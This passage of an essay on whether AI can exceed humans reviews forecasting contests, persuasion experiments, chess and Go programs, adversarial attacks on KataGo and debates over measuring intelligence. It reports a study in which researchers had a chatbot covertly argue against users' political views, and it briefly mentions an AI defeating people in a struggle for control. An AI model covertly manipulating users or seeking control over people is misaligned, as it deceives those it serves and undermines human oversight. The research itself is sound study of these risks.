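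Many of the spring tournament's questions weren't geopolitical, such as one about how many cars Tesla would deliver. The Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete as individuals, has included questions about elections in Nepal and a possible American attack on Iran. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot came third. A bot was leading the summer contest on 20 August, according to interim standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but no longer thinks so.

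Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because AI has not moved meaningfully ahead of trained people. Their explanation has not been tested much, because bots should reach rough equality with people whether or not people are near the limit. The difference is whether bots then stay level or eventually pull ahead, as chess programs did. Alexander considers forecasting a good test case for this reason, and expects the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two. The change from spring to summer was much too small to show whether the bots have levelled off. Even if they do, the cause might be a shared lack of information, in which case better data could help them improve again.

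### Persuasion

AI has a clearer lead in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading language models with several groups of people in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

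| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had many advantages. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then used more facts and improved by one point, which could have been chance, but remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

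The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so some of the AI's success may have come from people being unable to check what it told them.

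This fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's general account. They considered speed an important human limitation but thought it was irrelevant in most areas, and they gave persuasion as an example of a task at which people are near the limit. At least in typed conversations with strangers, speed made a large difference and left plenty of room above human performance. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test face-to-face persuasion or persuasion by someone the listener already trusts, where people may do better.

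The exact prediction, however, concerns persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and people lose almost nothing by changing their minds about a government policy. In the fourth experiment, which came closer to testing this, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed a similar test with a £20 bonus and pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe their £1 donation as low-stakes. Nobody has yet properly tested the exact prediction, and it would be hard to do ethically because researchers can't talk people into doing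 themselves serious harm.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment.

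Outside an experiment, a persuader also needs an opportunity to make its case. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters. After giving people a month to get used to it, they told the chatbot to argue covertly against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary version for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

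Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, these effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the first figure is too uncertain to rule out zero. Velez and colleagues didn't include human persuaders, and they measured opinions, so their experiment tests neither part of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. It shows how little a very persuasive system may achieve when it has to wait for the subject to come up. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and added features that encouraged them to discuss economics, yet 40% of the users in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned.

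Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. If the covert arguments affected only the 60% who saw the subject come up, the average effect on those people was $0.034/0.6 \approx 0.057$ standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A chatbot that has to avoid suspicion can mention its point only briefly, so it can't use the long, fact-filled messages that made AI so persuasive in the other experiments. A more intelligent system might find better opportunities to make its point, but it would still depend on what people wanted to talk about.

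## Whether skill at one task carries over to others

A machine can surpass the best humans at a task with headroom without getting better at anything else. Claim (3), that one system could outperform people at virtually every such task, requires either skill that carries over between tasks or a learning method that works for almost any new task. The first arguments about whether skill carries over were about chess.

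### The chess prediction

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a similar forecast in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He wrote that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence", and one might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

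The computer scientist Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, returned to this passage after Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996. Davis pointed out that Deep Blue had no concept of a strategy or a fork. It couldn't even have answered whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one (it can't, because bishops move diagonally). It could only produce the next move, and that was still all it could do when it beat Kasparov a year later.

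The prediction had seemed reasonable because, for centuries, everyone who played chess well was a person who could also hold a conversation, so both abilities seemed to come from the same source. Deep Blue's designers found another way to play well, using fast search to make up for crude judgement. Success at a task is evidence of general ability only if no narrower method would have worked, and it is hard to know whether one would work until somebody finds it.

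Hofstadter later played down Deep Blue's achievement, saying in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* that we learn nothing from it about how people play chess or how Kasparov understands a chessboard. That is a fair criticism of AI as a science of the mind, but the forecast was still wrong.

Davis thought the 1996 match had proved Hofstadter right on a deeper point. Kasparov won by stepping back from the game, working out the program's weaknesses and exploiting them, and the program couldn't do the same to him. Deep Blue overcame that disadvantage in 1997, but Go programs have since shown it too.

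### Whether narrow success is a first step

Mitchell (2021), a computer scientist, argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that it is a fallacy to assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single scale, and that any advance on a narrow task therefore brings general AI closer. Journalists and companies often describe a narrow success as a first step towards general AI, which Mitchell attributes to this fallacy. Mitchell's examples are Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and the language model GPT-3.

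The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made the same complaint for decades and wrote a history of such claims, *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared them to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. According to Hubert Dreyfus, the recurring obstacle for researchers was common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing, such as that a cup must be upright to hold coffee.

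The comparison with the monkey suits Deep Blue well, since its chess chips and 8,000 chess features were no use for anything else. It works less well where a narrow project produces a tool that other projects can use. Climbing trees contributed nothing to rockets, but researchers have applied neural networks and self-play to many tasks beyond the first ones they tried.

The comparison is also doubtful for GPT-3, which was less narrow than Deep Blue. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2021), commenting on *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as StarCraft, and tasks with little data. But Ngo thought it was a mistake to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Five years later, Ngo seems to have been right about this,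 since the most general systems today are language models developed from the same line of work.

Mitchell also helps explain why chess misled people. We tend to judge how hard a task is by how much effort it takes us, and we hardly notice the effort of seeing, walking or following a conversation. When DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, Gary Marcus replied that charades is much harder for a machine, because it takes acting, language and an understanding of what other people are thinking. So a system that can do what people find hard may still fail at what they find easy.

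A task's name can suggest a broader skill than a system has learned. Mitchell describes programs that beat the human baseline, usually set by online workers, on language tests with names like "reading comprehension." Headlines then announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. But some of the programs had done well by using statistical patterns in the questions, which wouldn't have helped them read an ordinary book. Their skill hadn't carried over even to other examples of the ability the test was supposed to measure.

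### General methods and general systems

Each of AlphaZero's three games needed its own network. A Go network can't play chess at all, because it outputs only a probability for each of the 361 points where a stone could go, plus one for passing, and none of these can represent a knight move. As *Learning to Play* notes, people designed different input and output layers for each game.

AlphaZero's skill at chess didn't help it learn shogi. A person who knows chess has a head start at shogi because both games involve trapping a king, but AlphaZero trained a separate network for shogi, starting from random parameters. Silver and colleagues reused nearly all of the method's settings without adjusting them for each game, so the engineers' knowledge of how to train such a program did carry over.

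MuZero extended the method to games whose rules the program doesn't know. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it three functions to learn:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns what the program has observed so far, such as the last few board positions, into a list of numbers $s^0$. The function $g$ takes such a list and a possible move $a^k$, and predicts the next list and any points $r^k$ that the move would score. The function $f$ then suggests what to play next and estimates the final result, as AlphaZero's network does. By applying $g$ repeatedly, MuZero can look ahead without being told how the pieces move. The lists don't have to describe the board in a way a person would recognise, because training only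 adjusts them until the predicted points, moves and results are accurate.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained it on 57 Atari games, where it outscored the best earlier system in 42. Its median score was about 20 times that of human testers. But looking ahead helped much less in Atari than in Go, perhaps because MuZero's predictions about Atari games were less accurate. They also note that their method doesn't directly cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

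Developers have had to change less and less to apply a system to a new task:

| System | What people change for a new task |
|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Nearly everything, including the chips |
| AlphaZero | The rules and the network's inputs and outputs, followed by a new training run |
| MuZero | The network's inputs and outputs, followed by a new training run |
| Language model | Often only the instructions |

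A method that works on 60 games is good evidence for a limited version of claim (2). Developers can probably build a system that beats people at tasks that have a score and that a program can easily practise, without a new idea for each one. The method's success is much weaker evidence for claim (3). When DeepMind moved from chess to shogi, its staff recognised the new task, connected the program to it and started the training. One would most expect a general system to do those parts of the job itself.

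If a system could do them, a general method would amount to a general system, though perhaps a very slow one. The Atari version of MuZero used 20 billion frames of play, which is more than ten years at 60 frames a second. A more data-efficient version used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days, and still had a median score seven times that of the testers. That much practice may be feasible in a video game that runs on a computer, but not on a patient who needs an operation tomorrow.

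### Blind spots in Go programs

Skill can also fail to carry over within a single game. KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by self-play and is far stronger than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The training resembled AlphaZero's, except that the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

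The first adversary exploited the way games end, by setting up positions where KataGo passed too early and lost under the computer rules it was using. This trick worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A simple patch that stopped KataGo from passing early defeated the trick completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against the patched version.

The second adversary exploited KataGo's mistake about which stones were safe. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary led KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo's network usually put its chance of winning above 99% until just before the adversary captured the whole ring, often until the move before. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

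The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the same strategy without computer help, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

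The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, so too little search doesn't seem to explain the losses. People have also used the same strategy to beat several other leading Go programs, so the weakness doesn't seem to be specific to KataGo.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against one of the retrained networks. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested that defence and two others against newly trained adversaries. For one of the new defences, they put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of training. In each round, it learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then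 learned to beat it. For the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the usual kind.

The table gives the results for ring attacks, including figures from Wang and colleagues and from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. The adversary differs between some rows.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
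|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

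The defences made attacks harder, but none of them removed the weakness. One new adversary beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The latest network they tested dates from May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat.

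The programs trained with these defences learned to handle the rings in their training games but could still lose to a ring with a slightly different shape or a different group inside it. A Go teacher can explain the ring problem to a beginner in a few minutes, and the beginner will then recognise rings of any size. If what the programs learn about one ring carries over so poorly to the next, it would be rash to assume that superhuman Go skill carries over to anything outside Go.

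The most likely cause is self-play. A program trained only against copies of itself learns from the positions those copies reach, and nothing in the training pushed them to build these rings. In theory, idealised self-play ends with a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training falls well short of that. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a more varied set of opponents.

KataGo is still superhuman against opponents who simply try to play good Go, but some humans who know its weakness can beat it regularly. Enthusiasts and professionals used it for about three years, apparently without noticing the problem. The comparison with people is also slightly unfair, because nobody can play millions of games against an unchanging human champion to find the champion's worst habit. A human who lost to the ring strategy would be on guard in the next game, whereas KataGo's network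 doesn't change between games.

### Blocked positions in chess

Stockfish scores the blocked position as a win for White because it counts White's extra pieces and usually can't search far enough ahead to reach the draw. A person can see that White has no way to break through, but the game is only drawn under a rule that ends it after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* reports a similar error in a puzzle from ordinary play, and adds that Leela, an engine based on a neural network, does no better on these positions.

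This weakness has mattered little in practice. According to a comment on the same post, Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a long series of test games, and detecting such positions has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. It would apparently be easy to make a slightly weaker Stockfish that understood them. The post's main argument is that an AI could similarly defeat people in a struggle for control while remaining worse than them at some things. That is plausible, since a superintelligence needs to be better than people at virtually all tasks, but not in every possible situation. But a weak spot is harmful if opponents can steer towards it, as they can in Go.

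### The case for specialists

Some researchers think developers shouldn't aim for a single system that does everything. Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that specialised systems will beat general ones at the tasks they specialise in. They say, for example, that one AI should fold proteins and another should fold laundry.

Goldfeder and colleagues give several reasons for favouring specialised systems. An organism that can live in many environments rarely has the ideal traits for any of them. Training a network on several tasks can make it worse at each, an effect called negative transfer, because the tasks compete for the same parameters. AlphaFold did so well because DeepMind designed its network and training for proteins. Many of the largest language models also send each piece of text through only some of their parts, which the researchers take as a sign that even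 general systems work best by specialising internally.

Their mathematical argument is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Suppose a program is looking for a good solution to some problem. Let $f$ be the function that gives each possible solution its value, let $m$ be the number of different solutions that the program tries, and let $d$ be the list of values it finds. Then for any two search methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

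$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum covers every possible function $f$. Averaged over all possible problems, every method does equally well, and none beats trying solutions at random.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three lamps, each on or off, and someone who has seen the first two has to guess the third. Guessing that it matches the second lamp is right in exactly four of the eight possible patterns, and so is guessing the opposite. No rule does better, because for any state of the first two lamps, there is one pattern with the third lamp on and one with it off.

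But if all three lamps are on the same switch, only two of the eight patterns can occur, and the first rule is always right. The theorem still holds, but it averages over six patterns that never happen. Real problems have regularities too. Objects keep their shape when they move, nearby places have similar weather, and the same arithmetic works for money and for bridges. Nearly all of the functions in the theorem's sum lack such regularities, like the patternless rules that neither people nor machines could write down.

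The theorem therefore rules out generality in the sense of being good at every computable task. Goldfeder and colleagues use it mainly, and correctly, against definitions that require this. They are also right that a method succeeds only by fitting the problems it is applied to. But the theorem doesn't imply that those problems have to be as narrow as chess or protein folding. A method could fit the regularities of the physical world and human language, which would cover most of the tasks people care about.

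Their argument about limited resources is stronger. They note that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. With a finite number of tasks, the result depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 100 units of training to learn, and 60 of those units teach something that all ten tasks need. Ten separate specialists would need 1,000 units, but one general system would need only $60 + 10 \times 40 = 460$. A developer with 500 units could therefore train one system that does all ten tasks, but only five specialists.

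The same developer could use all 500 units on chess, and would probably get a better chess player than the general system. So a specialist trained with enough units can beat a general system at its own task, even when general training takes fewer units to cover many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together helps when the tasks share structure. They also allow that a general system might match a protein specialist if it contained specialised parts, so the dispute is partly about how to build general systems.

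None of this means that the general system must be worse than people. A system $S$ could be worse than the best specialist at every task and still be superhuman at all of them. Claim (3) only requires $S(t) > H(t)$ for virtually every task with headroom, which is compatible with $S(t) < N(t)$, where $N(t)$ is the best specialist's score. Goldfeder and colleagues dislike the word "general", but the adaptable AI they hope for, which they would judge by how fast it learns new tasks, is quite close to what claim (3) describes.

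### Language models at chess

Chess is useful for comparing the two kinds of system because dedicated engines are so strong and language models are trained on a lot of text about the game. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that lost every game against Stockfish's weakest setting because it kept making illegal moves. It also cites an estimated rating of about 1750 for the later GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was the only general model tested that did better than the average chess.com player, who is rated 611. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, is rated 2839 there.

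More recent models play much better. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had each model play 32 games against eight engines of different strengths. They used the results to place the models on the website Lichess's rating scale, which differs from chess.com's.

| Player | Rating on the Lichess scale |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
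| QUEEN (language model joined to a chess network) | 2697 |
| Median FIDE master, two titles below grandmaster | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

By the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score an average of four to five points in 100 games against the median grandmaster, who would have little chance against a dedicated engine. The model's rating is based on only 32 games and is probably accurate to within a hundred points or so, but the gap to the median grandmaster is far larger. Newer models such as Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra weren't tested and may well do better.

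The general models mostly play sensible moves. On a set of 1,000 positions from human games, 89% of Gemini's first moves and 97% of QUEEN's avoided a mistake, which Bhaskar and colleagues define as a move that lowers the expected result by at least ten percentage points. This difference compounds over a game, because each move is another chance to make a mistake. If mistakes were independent, Gemini would play 40 moves without one in about 1% of games, and QUEEN in about 31%.

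QUEEN has roughly a thousandth as many parameters as the largest models. It combines a small general language model with Leela's network, which plays at close to superhuman level even without search. Added layers let the language model use Leela's internal representation of the position while it writes. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained these layers on simple questions, such as which pieces attack a given square. They then had the model analyse a position and the positions after its three most promising moves, and trained it on an explanation that combined these analyses. Stockfish filtered out bad moves. This process is much like AlphaZero's training loop, but with written analysis instead of numbers. Seven rounds of this training raised the model's rating from 1782 to 2697.

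Most of QUEEN's skill depends on both the specialist inside it and the simple questions that taught the language model to interpret that specialist's knowledge. When the researchers replaced Leela's network with a written list of where the pieces stood, the model's rating before those seven rounds fell from 1782 to 514, which is what a model gets for losing every game. The rating fell just as far when they kept Leela's network but left out the simple questions.

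A language model can also become strong at chess without a separate chess engine inside it. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* describes a Llama language model that reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess, though on yet another rating scale. The general models' weakness therefore seems more likely to come from how little of their training goes into chess, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect, than from the basic design of language models. It is harder to tell how much of the general models' improvement comes from better reasoning overall, because their developers generally don't publish how much chess the training included.

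The general models did better at explaining their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly, against 2.76 for QUEEN, although Sol was also the judge and may have favoured its own style. Leela and Stockfish don't give explanations in words. Today's language models are therefore nearly the reverse of Deep Blue. They can answer whether a bishop will ever change colour and can discuss poetry, but a good grandmaster beats them at chess.

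Chess probably favours specialised programs more than most tasks do, because a chess program can play against itself as much as its developers can pay for and learn from the exact result of each game. No program can practise persuasion this way, and general language models beat champion debaters at persuading people through typed text. A general system can therefore outperform the best people tested at one task and still play chess far worse than grandmasters and chess engines.

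## Whether intelligence is one quantity, and how evenly AI abilities rise

Language models' abilities are so uneven that it is hard to say whether the models are more or less intelligent than people. Some critics think there is no answer, because minds differ in too many ways for anyone to rank them. If they are right, talk of machines "smarter than humans" may be confused as well as speculative.

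### The objection to a single scale

The writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, objects to graphs that show intelligence rising along a single scale, like loudness in decibels, from a small animal to a genius. He argues that if such a scale existed, we could correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus on it, and nobody can. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, far more than any person could, but it is very bad at most of what we do. Kelly concludes that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking and that "smarter than humans" means nothing.

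In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Measuring it with a single number would require listing all the kinds of task, weighting each one, and adding up the scores. They argue that a different list with different weights would be about as reasonable and could give a very different result. A list of things people do well would also favour people, and they ask why apes, which presumably have general intelligence too, shouldn't be the standard.

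Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange" intelligence because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways we would never see in a person. One absurd mistake is therefore weak evidence about what else a system can do, just as optical illusions don't show that people are stupid. A high IQ score is equally weak evidence. In people it may go along with wider abilities, but that link could easily fail in a machine, just as chess programs played well without being able to hold a conversation.

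Kelly also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", and compares AI with industrial machines, which as a group can outrun and outlift anyone, though no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our minds and AI systems have different designs. These are reasonable guesses, but they are different from the claim about meaning. Kelly can't easily hold both, because predicting that no machine will do everything better than people requires understanding what doing so would involve.

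### The Legg-Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to put all minds on one scale. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and pays the agent a dollar for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, but if the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

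The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including ones with chance events. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, which Legg and Hutter require to lie between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so a simple environment has a small $K$. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. Some weighting like this is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally.

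Deep Blue scores very badly. If the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits, even perfect chess could add no more than $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$, to the total, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter point out that a much cruder program, which just keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, would beat it by picking up small regularities in a great many environments. They weren't sure how people would do. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, so people might not score far above some learning algorithms.

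A theoretical agent called AIXI would get the highest possible score. Nobody can build it, because no program can calculate $K$ in general, and for the same reason nobody can calculate any agent's exact score.

Most of the dispute is about the weights. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits those numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents for reasoning this way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One can prefer simple explanations without thinking that success in simple environments matters more.

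It matters much more under this formula. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that nearly all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet the ones that take 100 or fewer determine almost the whole score. Running a hospital or negotiating a treaty would presumably take far more bits to describe, so a machine could become much better than people at both with hardly any change in its score.

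The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the length of a description. Legg and Hutter knew this and thought it harmless, because switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. But ten bits change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that one can choose a language that gives 99.9% of the weight to a single environment, in which an agent that starts with one action gets the full reward forever and an agent that starts with another gets nothing forever. The first agent scores above 0.999 and the second below 0.001, however well they can do in other environments. With a suitable language, any program can get almost the highest score, even one that does nothing. Leike and Hutter regard such languages as unnatural, but they know of no accepted test for a natural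 one.

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, now use the score only as a loose guide. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the score to tasks of present and future human interest. This would make it much more relevant, but it would lose many of its mathematical guarantees. Someone would also have to decide which tasks to include, a choice that Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider arbitrary.

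Whether AI has surpassed humans depends heavily on which tasks are counted. In *Human ≠ AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) considered average performance across all possible problems and concluded that a single program combining the AI abilities of the time would already outperform any person. It could translate between hundreds of languages, win most games and infer someone's age and sex from a photograph of their retina. Few people would say that AI had overtaken humans by 2020, so most people must be judging by a different list of tasks.

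### Better at everything

A single scale is only necessary when each side is better at something. Take two tasks, each marked out of 10. System A scores 9 and 2, and system B scores 5 and 5. If the first task has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the totals are

$$A = 9w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 7w, \qquad B = 5$$

A is ahead if $w$ is greater than $3/7$, and B is ahead if it is smaller. With equal weights A wins by 5.5 to 5, but B wins if the second task counts twice as much as the first, and no fact about A or B determines which weighting is right.

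A third system, C, scores 10 on both tasks. Its total is 10 for every $w$, so it beats both of the others. The two tasks don't need comparable units, because C would still come first on each if an examiner re-marked the second task out of 1,000 or made its top marks harder to get. We could say that C is better, but not how many times more intelligent it is.

Superintelligence, defined as being better than people at everything, is a comparison of this kind. Claim (3) requires $S(t) > H(t)$ for each task separately, without adding scores across tasks. The objection to a single scale therefore doesn't apply to it, though it is a problem for anyone who wants to plot intelligence on a graph or say that it doubles every year.

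The usual wording, "virtually everything", brings back some of the difficulty. A machine might beat people at 999 tasks out of 1,000 and lose only at comforting frightened children. A critic could divide that one task into a thousand, one for each thing that frightens children, and the machine would then lose at just over half the list. Whether a machine is better at "virtually everything" therefore depends on how people divide up tasks and which ones they care about, so borderline cases will have no exact answer. A machine whose only weaknesses looked trivial on any sensible list would still count.

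The list has to leave out some environments. Leike and Hutter proved that if it includes every computable environment, no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in at least one. For any agent and any rival that behaves differently, one can design an environment that rewards the agent forever after their choices first differ and gives the rival nothing. A chess champion who played properly would lose a game that rewarded only a beginner's blunder. Even AIXI would do worse than some very stupid programs in environments designed for those programs. This is not a serious problem for Bostrom's definition, which covers only "domains of interest".

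*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on 1 April, parodies these objections by "proving" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Garfinkel and colleagues argue that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because nobody can say whether it refers to height, weight, volume or some combination of measurements, though they admit that lamp posts already exceed people in narrow dimensions. They also argue that humans are universally large, because anyone can stand on a chair, and that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. These last two arguments parody ones much like those of Deutsch and of Narayanan and Kapoor.

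The AI Futures Project uses the parody to answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote that intelligence isn't measurable on a one-dimensional scale, especially across species. A jumbo jet is certainly larger than a person, even though it may be unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is also larger. Likewise, Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Einstein.

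The jet is like system C. It is longer, taller, wider and heavier than a person, so the choice of measure doesn't matter. This seems to fully answer the claim that the comparison is meaningless, but it doesn't show that any AI will resemble the jet. Current systems look more like the snake, and whether that changes depends on how far different abilities improve together.

### The general factor in human test scores

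In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, explained this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the evidence since then.

Psychologists measure this tendency by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the difference between people. In typical sets of tests, this general factor accounts for 40–60% of the variation. If there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same correlation $r$, its share is

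$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, their first principal component explains 52% of the variance. With five unrelated tests it would still explain 20%, so a modest percentage is weaker evidence that intelligence is one quantity than it appears.

The general factor predicts school results and job performance, and the versions that researchers extract from quite different sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95. But it needn't correspond to any single ability in the brain. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlap between tests could produce it. If each test draws at random on 40 of 100 unrelated small skills, two tests will share about 16 skills, which gives a correlation of $16/40 = 0.4$. Across five such tests, a general factor would account for 52% of the variation in scores, well within the human range, although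 nobody in this example has any general ability. Another theory is that improving one ability improves others, as when a child who reads well picks up more words and then reads better still.

If all of an AI's skills depend on one underlying ability, improving that ability will raise the weakest skills along with the rest. If the general factor instead comes from overlap in the skills that tasks require, performance on a task that shares few skills with the others can lag indefinitely.

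### A general factor in AI benchmarks

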